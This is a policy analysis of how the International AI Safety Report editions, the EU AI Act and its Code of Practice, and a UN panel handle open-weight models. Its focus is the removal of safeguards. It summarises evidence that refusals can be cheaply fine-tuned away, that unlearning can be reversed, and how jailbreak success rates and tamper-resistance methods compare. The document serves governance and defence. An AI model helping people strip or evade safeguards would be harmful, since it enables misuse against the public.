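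The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* separates open-weight models from open-source ones and covers the benefits in much more detail. The computing to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, far more than most companies and universities, and even some governments, can pay. With published weights, they can adapt a model that somebody else paid to train, for example to a minority language.

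The International AI Safety Report drew less certain conclusions about competition, which it called a key evidence gap. Open weights help small companies build products, but the large companies that publish them may benefit more in the long run. Their models can become the industry standard, they can use outsiders' improvements for free, and they can recruit people who already know their tools.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced AI capabilities. Its section on open weights no longer covers competition and gives more emphasis to access for poorer regions and to letting users keep sensitive data on their own devices. The report also comes closer to a judgement, saying that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits may outweigh the added risk of publishing the weights, depending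 on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. This covers the easier case but does not help much with a model that is both very useful and possibly dangerous.

The International AI Safety Report moved its discussion of open weights from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management. Removing a model's safeguards makes it easier to misuse the model for any purpose they were meant to block. It is not a separate kind of harm, so the discussion fits better under risk management.

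### What the writers say about removing safeguards

The interim edition's two passages on open release did not mention removing safeguards, although Gade and colleagues had stripped them from Llama 2 the year before. The edition did say that users could get around the safeguards of AI models in general "with relative ease", for instance by jailbreaking. It also said that nobody had a practical way to withdraw an open model that turned out to have dangerous abilities.

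The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 stated explicitly that both open and closed models can have safeguards, but that these are "easier to remove for open models". It did not qualify this or describe it as disputed. It cited one source for the claim that people with the weights can get around safeguards and three for the claim that people can fine-tune models for harmful purposes. It gave no costs or success rates.

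The report gave content filters and limited training data as examples of built-in safeguards that people can circumvent. These are very different, because a user can leave out a filter, while O'Brien and colleagues showed later in 2025 that the filtering of training data can be much harder to undo.

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) gave more evidence that people are removing safeguards in practice. It reported that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, and that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. The four discussions of open models give no other figure for how little work it takes to undo a safeguard.

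In section 3.4 of the 2026 edition, the writers say that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models, though the executive summary still has "easier". They cite nine sources and describe three things a malicious person can do:

- fine-tune the model to make it better at a harmful task
- delete the parts of the code that are there to prevent harmful use
- undo the model's safety training

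The International AI Safety Report also gives no price for removing safeguards. "Much easier" could mean that removal costs a million dollars instead of ten million, but in published experiments on Llama models it cost a few hundred dollars or less. A minister judging who might misuse an open model needs to know that almost anyone with the skill can afford to remove its refusals.

The International AI Safety Report says that many users will lack the ability or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious people. This is true when users have to remove the safeguards themselves, but it understates the problem, because someone without the skill can download a model that another person has already altered. The report's own update had described such models three months earlier.

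The update's figure of about 50% success for attackers with ten attempts comes from developers' reports on prompt injection, which the update describes as giving a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The attackers did not change any weights, so the figure is not a success rate for removing safeguards. One of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, is open-weight, but it was given the same kind of test as the closed models.

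The figure still matters for marginal risk because it suggests that skilled attackers often defeat closed models' safeguards too. However, the attacks' success rate in the reported tests had been falling slightly.

### Methods meant to resist tampering

The International AI Safety Report has been sceptical of tamper-resistant safeguards throughout, although one method has gained support. The interim edition discussed only unlearning. It said that an unlearned model would ideally stay unable to do the harmful task even after a small amount of fine-tuning, but that in practice the methods often failed and could damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

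The January 2025 edition covers methods that make a model perform worse if someone tampers with its weights. It calls these methods "nascent" and says they greatly reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. It also describes a way of separating a model's safe capabilities from its unsafe ones, so that a developer could publish only the safe part. This approach has problems too, including that it requires access to the source data.

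The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update still called techniques for safeguarding open-weight models "immature". Researchers had tried to remove whole concepts, such as violence, from a model's internal workings, but people who knew how to fine-tune could often restore them. The update cited recent evidence suggesting that filtering harmful topics out of the training data could prevent misuse more robustly.

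The International AI Safety Report went further in 2026, stating that filtering training data can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. It cites a single source for this, and the figure matches the result of O'Brien and colleagues, who compared how much retraining different safeguards could withstand. The most encouraging finding about open-weight safeguards thus rests on one study of fairly small models. Stephen Casper, who worked on that study, has been one of the report's writers since the interim edition, which is not improper, since the writers are there for their expertise.

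The figure is also weak evidence of safety in absolute terms. An attacker may still have the resources to remove a safeguard that survives ten times as much retraining as one that fails almost immediately.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 also says that major developers have begun to use such techniques in real releases. It gives OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example and notes OpenAI's finding that maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI's researchers removed the model's refusals easily, and the altered model stayed below the threshold because it was not capable enough, so the result is not evidence that anyone has made a tamper-resistant model.

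The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the real-world effectiveness of these methods as a key evidence gap, where the 2025 edition had named competition. It adds that people can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples, and that it is difficult to test how well a safeguard will hold up.

Better tamper resistance would also be useful for closed models, because their weights can leak. The 2025 edition mentions that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, reportedly leaked before Meta released it, and argues that protections designed for open-weight models would probably still be useful after such a leak. The 2026 edition devotes a separate box to theft. It states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights was known as of December 2025, but warns that data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could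 remove the safeguards from a model more capable than any open one. Some protections against theft, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years to put in place.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The interim edition's passages on open release and section 2.4 of the 2025 edition do not estimate the gap between open and closed models. The November 2025 update puts it at less than a year and says it has shortened over time. The 2026 edition repeats that estimate, based on an Epoch AI index that combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The caption to its chart puts the gap at approximately one year, so the estimate is rough.

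The International AI Safety Report points to releases that narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. By August, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was the highest-ranked open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, a widely used comparison. That month OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

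The estimate soon became dated. The February edition used evidence published before December 2025, and Epoch AI has since found an average gap of only four months for the period from January 2026. A yearly report will always have this problem, which is one reason to issue updates between editions. A government that relied on the February edition late in 2026 could easily overestimate by months how long it had to prepare for a new capability in open models.

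Section 3.4 does not connect the gap with the extra safeguards that several developers added to new models in 2025 because of the risk from biological weapons. The update had named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among these developers. The safeguards included real-time monitoring, which developers cannot apply to open-weight models that people run themselves.

### Marginal risk, from consensus to "one approach"

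The interim edition mentions marginal risk in one sentence, which says that the risk of deliberate misuse depends on what people could do with closed models and other technology, such as internet search. The January 2025 edition reports a "high-level consensus" that this is how to evaluate the risks of openness. It says the comparison would help keep any intervention in proportion to the danger.

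There was consensus on assessing the marginal risk of open models, but much less agreement on how large that risk was. According to the International AI Safety Report, most research did not evaluate it at all. The report cited early studies in which people with a 2023 chatbot and people with only the internet found information about biological weapons at similar rates. By contrast, it cited several studies showing that the open release of image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual abuse images of children and intimate images made without consent. NTIA had reached much the same position six months earlier.

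The early biology studies could not settle whether later models would help people obtain biological weapons. The interim edition found no strong evidence that AI systems of the time did so, but added that researchers had barely assessed future large-scale threats and could hardly rule them out. Two months later, NTIA stated much less cautiously that no current model gave any such help.

The 2025 edition also explains how marginal risk can mislead. If each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% over the level left by the previous release, no single release looks alarming, but after 15 of them the chance has doubled. The report calls this the "boiling frog" problem. To avoid it, the report says, companies or regulators must first set a stable limit on tolerable risk and compare each release with that limit. In the example, a limit of one and a half times the original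 chance would stop the ninth release, although it raises the chance by the same 5% as the first.

NTIA's test sets no limit on total risk, so every release raises the baseline for the next one. The solution in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report would fix this, but somebody would have to choose the limit and estimate the total risk, which nobody can yet do with much precision.

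The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes marginal risk as "one approach" and calls it complex in practice. It does not say that the earlier consensus has broken down, so this may be a change of emphasis rather than opinion. It repeats the warning that small increases in risk can add up, but section 3.4 omits the previous edition's proposed remedy, which was to set a stable limit first.

Like NTIA, the International AI Safety Report discusses defences outside the model, briefly in 2025 and in a whole section of the 2026 edition. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and organisations can require more than a password to log in. The report cautions that there is little concrete evidence of how well most of these defences work against harms that involve AI.

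### What the writers list for policymakers

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 ends its section on open weights with six challenges for policymakers working on model release. Most are general, such as gathering evidence of marginal risk, monitoring how risks change as technology develops, and weighing risks against benefits. The most practical advice is that governments cannot enforce a requirement for permanent watermarks on the output of open language models, because developers do not know how to make watermarks that users cannot remove, and that technical restrictions on fine-tuning are infeasible once the weights are public.

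Some developers publish models under licences that forbid harmful uses. The International AI Safety Report says these terms may deter people who worry about legal liability, but they do not physically prevent misuse, and criminals can ignore them.

The 2026 edition lists measures that different people could take:

| Who would act | Measure | Main limit once people can alter the model |
|---|---|---|
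| Developer | Filter harmful material out of the training data | An attacker may teach the material to the model or supply it in a prompt |
| Developer | Give auditors full access before release | The audit may miss dangerous abilities if auditors test only the unaltered model |
| Developer | Release the model to progressively larger groups | Any group that receives the weights can copy them |
| Company building on the model | Report incidents and respond to them | The company sees only what happens in its own product |
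| Hosting platform | Remove models that people have modified for harm | People keep their copies and can post them elsewhere |

The first two columns come from the International AI Safety Report, and the limits follow from evidence in the report or in the studies of safeguard removal. The report mentions some of these limits. The 2025 edition called removal from hosting platforms a "sufficient barrier" to many casual malicious users. The 2026 edition replaced "sufficient" with "significant", a claim that is easier to defend.

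The 2026 edition also raises two legal questions without answering them. One is who should be accountable when somebody modifies an open-weight model and causes harm. The original developer, the person who modified the model and the platform that hosted it could all have some responsibility. The other is whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions, for instance from reporting to regulators. The United States has since reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review, a choice the 2026 edition neither supports nor opposes.

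The International AI Safety Report calls the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may commit itself to measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, which gave a similar warning in July 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The dilemma is worse for open weights because their release cannot be reversed.

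### What a policymaker can infer

The 2026 edition gives good reason to assume that a determined person can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, that no technique reliably prevents this, and that nobody can recall the model once it is released. A government can therefore reject the claim that a model is safe to publish because it refuses harmful requests. It can also rule out policies that depend on controlling what people do with the weights on their own machines.

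The edition does not show whether governments should restrict open weights. It does not estimate how much additional harm altered models cause overall, or set a level of capability at which publishing the weights becomes too dangerous. A measure's inclusion in its list does not indicate how well the measure works. The edition lists staged release, for example, but does not recommend it over a ban or over doing nothing.

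This restraint is well founded, because two governments can accept the same evidence and reasonably reach different decisions. A country with no large AI company may depend on open models to get AI in its own languages, while another may care more about cyberattacks on its hospitals. The International AI Safety Report said in 2025 that there is "no single correct answer" and that the result will depend on priorities. Scientists can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it a country should accept.

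Avoiding recommendations also makes it easier for rival governments to support the same report. If the report recommended limits on open weights, countries whose companies publish them might dismiss the evidence along with the advice. The United States still left the panel, but China, Britain and the EU stayed.

A ranking could also go out of date quickly. In January 2025 there would have been little reason to rank data filtering far ahead of unlearning, since the study that best supports that order did not yet exist. Governments that had built rules around an early ranking might have found those rules hard to change.

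The case against restraint is that an unranked list gives limited help to someone who has to choose. It mixes measures that could keep a dangerous ability from becoming available with ones that mainly inconvenience casual users. Officials with little technical knowledge may pick whichever is cheapest or least controversial and cite the report as support. Since nobody can undo a release, time lost on a weak measure could matter a great deal.

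The International AI Safety Report could do more to prevent this without recommending a policy. How long a safeguard survives retraining is a scientific question, and the report already answers it when it compares filtering with defences added after training. It could compare the other measures in the same way, stating which kinds of attacker each one stops and how strong the evidence is. Governments would still decide whether to require any of them.

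The International AI Safety Report goes beyond listing in one place, section 3.4, which states that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". It says they should run the tests used for closed models and additional ones, because malicious people can fine-tune a model to remove its protections. This is advice to developers, so it does not strictly break the rule against recommending policies. A government could make it a law, a condition for buying a model or part of a voluntary code, or could ignore it. But it sets a clearer standard than anything in NTIA's recommendations, which did not ask evaluators to test a model without its safeguards.

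## The EU Code of Practice and the removal of safeguards

European Union law requires developers to assess the risks of a highly capable model before release. Neither the AI Act nor its accompanying Code of Practice bans publishing weights, but companies that sign the Code agree to consider what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards, and not to release the model if the risk is unacceptable. The people who remove the safeguards almost never acquire duties of their own.

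### Open models in the AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models apply to providers, meaning those who develop such a model and put it on the EU market. Among other things, Article 53 requires providers to document the model for regulators, give information about it to companies that want to build products on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

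Providers of free and open-source models do not need the two sets of documents, but they still need the copyright policy. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, so publishing the weights is not enough to qualify for the exemption. A provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data from people who want the model, unless the collection is strictly for security.

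The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add other models. The class depends on what a model can do, so a developer cannot remove a model from it by training the model to refuse harmful requests. The definition in President Biden's executive order had the same effect.

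Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55, whether or not they publish the weights. They must evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and hacking. According to Recital 114, providers should do the necessary evaluations particularly before they first put the model on the market.

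Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, along with how a provider releases and distributes the model. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties, and the Act does not specify what a provider should do about removable safeguards.

### What signing the Code does

The Code, drawn up under Article 56 of the Act, gives providers more detail than the Act does. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that companies usually comply with product safety laws such as the Act by following harmonised standards, the detailed rules that European standards bodies write. The Code serves in place of those standards until they exist.

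Companies that sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But in all three drafts, signatories acknowledged that following the Code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance, and that a gap in it would not absolve them of responsibility for a systemic risk.

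The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, led the group on technical ways of reducing risk. The report avoids recommending policies, but Bengio's group had to write commitments that companies could sign and regulators could check.

The final Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs drafted that chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

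### From the first draft to the third

On 14 November 2024, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft lists "potential to remove guardrails" first among the possible sources of systemic risk other than a model's abilities and tendencies. It also calls for evaluators to use fine-tuning to find out everything a model can do, but it does not call for safeguards that would withstand fine-tuning.

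The drafters left several of the hardest questions about open weights for the public to answer:

- How could a provider monitor a model whose weights it has released, without major side effects for users?
- How could a provider that only publishes weights test the model as part of the products that other people build with it?
- How should such a provider respond to a serious incident?

The first draft also told companies to set out when they would withdraw or delete a model, but doing either would achieve little once the weights were public.

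The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) went much further on testing. Evaluators would have to try as hard as a realistic attacker. The suggested methods included disabling the safeguards and testing a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse. For every systemic risk, companies would compare the danger with and without safeguards, describe the conditions in which a safeguard was likely to fail, and say so if no adequate safeguard existed. A month later, the U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggested testing with and without safeguards, but only as guidance.

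The second draft was less convincing on what happens after release, because it relied on licences. A company that only published weights would have to enforce a licence requiring licensees to test the model in their own products as rigorously as the company itself did. If the company could not get enough information in other ways, the licence would also have to require companies using the model to share evidence of systemic risks. One proposed target was for half of licensees to report useful evidence about the most serious risks. This might work for a few business customers, but it could not work for a model with millions of downloads a month.

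The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. It dropped the numerical targets and reduced the text on systemic risk to 16 commitments. Companies would have to consider the "effectiveness and robustness" of their safeguards when analysing a risk. Like the second draft, it said that commitments might need adapting where weights are freely released, because providers then have different tools for reducing risk.

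| Text | On removing safeguards | On published weights |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Lists removal as a source of risk and asks for fine-tuning in tests of ability | Exempts them from weight security; asks the public how providers could monitor them |
| December 2024 | Asks for tests with safeguards disabled, and for a comparison of risk with and without them | Relies on licences for testing and monitoring |
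| March 2025 | Asks companies to consider how robust their safeguards are | Allows for different duties where weights are freely released |
| July 2025 | Requires safeguards to be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks | Ends weight security at publication; suggests holding weights back at first |

### What people asked for and what changed

The opening consultation on the Code drew 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336. The drafters summarised some of the feedback in notes to the second draft, mostly without saying which groups it came from.

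Some respondents asked which safeguards the Code would require. The drafters answered with a list of six kinds for companies to consider, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. They did not say which of these stay with a model after it is downloaded. The list was therefore more useful to companies with closed models, since those companies can use all six kinds.

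Other respondents objected to a rule that the safety report a company sends to the AI Office must be the same as the one it uses internally. The drafters removed the rule because they accepted that it might lead legal departments to demand approval before staff could research systemic risks. This was a loss for regulators assessing removability, who would want to see the same document as the company's managers if its researchers found that they could strip a model's safeguards in an afternoon.

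The second draft gave open-source developers some relief. The drafters suggested that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on open-ended safety research, but set the target at zero for companies that release only open-source models. They also set a zero target for these companies on sharing new evaluation tools. The drafters removed these targets, along with the rest, in March. The final text also omits the demanding licence duties and mentions watching for breaches of a model's terms of use only as one example of how to monitor the model.

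The drafters also became less willing to let benefits justify a risk. In November 2024 they proposed letting a company that presented a cost-benefit analysis go ahead with a model it would otherwise have held back. In December they encouraged companies to consider the benefits of deployment. The final rules on whether a risk is acceptable do not mention benefits. NTIA, by contrast, had wanted to weigh the marginal risks of open weights against their marginal benefits.

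Not every change made the Code stricter. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final version has less detail on companies' risk frameworks and relies more on general principles. For example, the second draft required companies to define an unacceptable level for every systemic risk. The final version requires them to define at least one level that the model has not yet reached and to explain how they use the levels to decide what is acceptable. A later update to BABL AI's *Second Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Released, Reflecting Stakeholder Feedback* reports that civil society groups complained that industry had too much influence on the text.

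AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent are the best-documented harm from open models, but they remain peripheral to the Code. In November 2024 the drafters asked how to deal with them. The final version gives them as examples of risks that a company should consider, but does not include them among the four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The models behind much of this material are also far too small to count as models with systemic risk, just as they fall below NTIA's size threshold.

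### The final text on removable safeguards

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. An appendix to the final *Safety & Security Chapter* lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk. The new wording improves on "potential to remove guardrails", which applies to every open-weight model. Vulnerability is a matter of degree, and a developer can measure it and try to reduce it.

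The central rule, Measure 5.1, requires signatories to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" and to take account of how they release the model. One of its examples is staged access to the model, which can include not publishing the weights at first.

Regulators could read the part about release in two ways. A lenient regulator could reason that a company that publishes weights cannot filter requests or close accounts, so the EU should expect less of it. A strict one could reason that publication lets anyone fine-tune the model, so its built-in safeguards have to withstand more.

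The strict reading fits the final chapter better. The safeguards are meant to keep systemic risks acceptable, and having fewer tools to deal with a risk does not reduce it. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Earlier drafts gave the lenient reading some support with a sentence about different tools for freely released weights, but the final chapter omits it.

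The glossary makes it difficult for a company to deny responsibility for altered versions of its model. In risk assessments, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. A company that tests only the version with safeguards that it plans to publish has therefore not assessed the whole model.

Under the Code's evaluation rules, evaluators must match the skills of the attackers in the scenario they are testing, using methods such as fine-tuning. They need access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, for which the drafters suggest at least 20 business days in most cases, and the resources to look for refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. CAISI's published tests of Chinese open-weight models would fall short of these rules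 because they left the refusals in place.

If a company's case for release relies on a particular safeguard, it has to test that safeguard in proportion to that reliance, including against fine-tuning. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective later, which is especially hard to judge for published weights because the company cannot update them.

The duty to protect weights from theft is separate. Before release, a company has to guard against threats including a group of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and it does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. Both limits are sensible, because there is little point in protecting weights from theft when anyone can download them or those of a more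 capable model. The other duties, such as monitoring and reporting incidents, continue after publication.

### What a company must show before publishing weights

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory has to:

1. Identify how the model could cause harm, taking account of how vulnerable its safeguards are to removal.
2. Measure what the model can do in the hands of someone as capable as the likely attackers.
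3. Test any safeguard that the decision depends on, including by fine-tuning the model.
4. Compare the results with its risk levels, leaving a safety margin in case people get around or switch off the safeguards.
5. Bring in independent evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.
6. Explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and what could make that explanation stop being true.

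In practice, a company can justify publishing the weights in two ways. The first is to show that the model's risks are acceptable even without its safeguards. OpenAI made this kind of argument for gpt-oss after attacking its own model. The second is to accept that the model has a dangerous ability and show that the safeguards will stop people from using that ability.

Developers of closed models routinely rely on the argument from safeguards. The argument is very hard to make for open-weight models because filters and refusals are easy to remove. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, but a search tool can supply what the model lacks. Under the Code, evaluators must take such tools into account if the company expects people to use them with the model.

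Suppose a company's new model can guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon, a risk the company has defined as unacceptable without strong safeguards. The company plans to offer the model as a service, with refusals, filters on biology questions and checks on customers. It tests these safeguards and finds that they work, so it can go ahead. When it then considers publishing the weights, its testers fine-tune the model, and the altered version helps the beginner with every step. Publishing the weights would also remove the filters and customer checks. Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed only if the risks are acceptable, so this company may sell access to the model but may not publish its weights.

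The Code can therefore rule out a release even though it does not ban open weights. The decision depends on what the model can do once people remove its safeguards, and on the lack of safeguards that withstand tampering. If someone developed a safeguard that did so reliably, the same company could release the same model.

### How firm that limit is

The companies themselves decide how much risk is acceptable. They have to justify the decision to the AI Office, but two companies could reach different conclusions from the same test results. A company that wanted to publish its weights could set its risk levels high enough to permit this. The AI Office could reject its reasoning, but perhaps not before the weights were published.

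The Code's biggest weakness for open-weight models is timing. Signatories must give the AI Office their safety report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with the main justification. The Code sets no period for officials to read the report and approve the release. Late review is tolerable for a closed model, because the company can still add a filter or withdraw the service. With published weights, officials could find a serious mistake in the report three weeks after thousands of people had downloaded copies that the company cannot withdraw.

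The list of measures a company should take when a risk is no longer acceptable has the same problem. It includes restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, which can do little once people have copies of the weights.

A company can also skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. This resembles marginal risk, but the conditions are tighter. The new model must score no higher on the relevant tests, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and must know of no difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk. A company would struggle to use a closed model as the reference for publishing the weights of an equally capable one, because publication removes the surrounding safeguards and lets anyone alter the model.

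A company also cannot simply point to a rival's open-weight model. It needs enough information about the reference model to have carried out the whole risk assessment itself, and the downloaded weights do not provide all of that information. NTIA's test was less strict because it took account of any equally capable open model, whoever made it. Signatories can still treat the models already available as evidence, but not as a shortcut through the risk assessment.

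Once the weights are public, a signatory must keep looking for signs that its assessment was wrong. It could watch code repositories, known malware and online forums for evidence of how people use the model. After learning that the model was involved in a serious incident, it generally has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death. These reports may help the authorities and the developers of later models.

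### Who is responsible for an altered model

The drafters also left the Commission to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. In *Third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the Commission promised guidance on this and on the open-source exemption. The European Commission (2025) issued its guidelines in July.

The basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on the individual case, but regulators will generally presume a significant change if the modification took more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is instead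 one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

Removing safeguards takes nowhere near this much computing. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes:

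6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

The threshold is about 800,000 times the compute that the fine-tuning needs. Reaching it would require training the model on about 8 trillion tokens. Even the lower substitute threshold for ordinary models, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, is about 8,000 times what the fine-tuning needs.

Attempts to undo stronger safeguards would also fall far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to try to teach their filtered models the missing biology. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than 1/250,000 of the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ operations.

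The basic test and the threshold conflict here. Removing the refusals from a model that can help with weapons could greatly increase its systemic risk, which sounds like a significant change under the basic test. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it describes as cases above the one-third threshold, so someone who strips a model for a few dollars could hardly be expected to conclude that they had become a provider.

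The Commission chose a high threshold to support innovation, with good reason. Thousands of companies, hospitals and researchers fine-tune models for harmless purposes. A threshold low enough to catch the removal of safeguards would catch nearly all of them, because regulators cannot tell from the amount of computing whether a model was trained to write medical notes or to stop refusing. Registration would also do little to deter someone who secretly alters a model to commit a crime, and other laws may already forbid doing so.

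A more precise rule could be based on the purpose or effect of the change. For example, the EU could impose duties on anyone who publicly distributes a version of a systemic-risk model with its safeguards deliberately removed. This rule would not affect the hospital, but it would also not cover someone who alters a model privately.

The original developer currently bears almost all the responsibility for addressing the removal of safeguards, and almost all of it applies before release. This makes the duty to test against fine-tuning attacks more important, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models are unlikely to deal with the person who later carries one out.

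### Signatories and enforcement

According to BABL AI, the companies that have committed to the Code include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral and OpenAI have published open-weight models, so not all developers of such models oppose the Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code, PPC Land reported. It still has to comply with the Act if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but it is not bound by the Code's specific commitments, such as making safeguards robust against fine-tuning. To require similar measures from Meta, the AI Office would have to argue that they fall under the general duty in Article 55 to assess and reduce systemic risks. Recital 110 would support that argument.

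BABL AI's list of major signatories includes no Chinese company. The Act also applies to Chinese developers that put models on the EU market, but a company with no offices or customers in Europe has less to lose by ignoring it.

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

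These powers work differently for open weights. The AI Office does not need a company's permission to test a published model, and can remove the safeguards itself and test the result. Its power to request information is more valuable, because the Office can use it to learn what the company knew before release, including whether its staff tried fine-tuning attacks, how the altered model performed and why managers considered the risk acceptable. A recall, the strongest of the three powers for a closed model, would only stop the company from distributing the weights further.

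Using these powers well takes skilled staff. When the Code came out, its chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to follow the hiring practices of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted experts from leading companies with higher pay and faster hiring. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. However, an open-weight model that has fallen behind the frontier may still be the most capable one that people can download and strip of its safeguards. If a higher threshold meant it no longer counted as a model with systemic risk, its developer would not have to test it without those safeguards.

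## Reviews by the UN scientific panel, the Singapore Consensus and China's standards body

The EU's rules have limited influence on Chinese developers, who publish most of the capable open-weight models. Chinese researchers or officials helped to write each of three other documents from 2026, none of which is binding. All three accept that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A UN panel favours common tests, a research agenda drawn up in Singapore calls for more work on safety, and a Chinese standards committee wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules for users.

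### The UN panel on lost control

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Two of the 40 members come from China and two from the United States, whose government did not nominate anyone for the latest *International AI Safety Report*. Members serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit their governments or the UN. They describe evidence and disagreements without prescribing policy, and no member has to endorse every point.

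The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares closed models with three degrees of openness, from publishing only the weights to developing the whole model in public. It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed models and "almost none" for all three degrees of openness, because other people can fine-tune an open model for malicious purposes. These ratings are fair for the period after release, but they leave out what a developer can do earlier, such as filtering the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues found much harder to undo than refusals.

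The panel treats lost visibility as a problem for gathering evidence as well as for enforcement. It wants developers and governments to track how AI behaves after release, using incident reports and anonymised data on how people use it. Developers have no such usage data for downloaded models. A government that waits for evidence of misuse, as NTIA advised, will therefore tend to learn more about closed models than about open ones.

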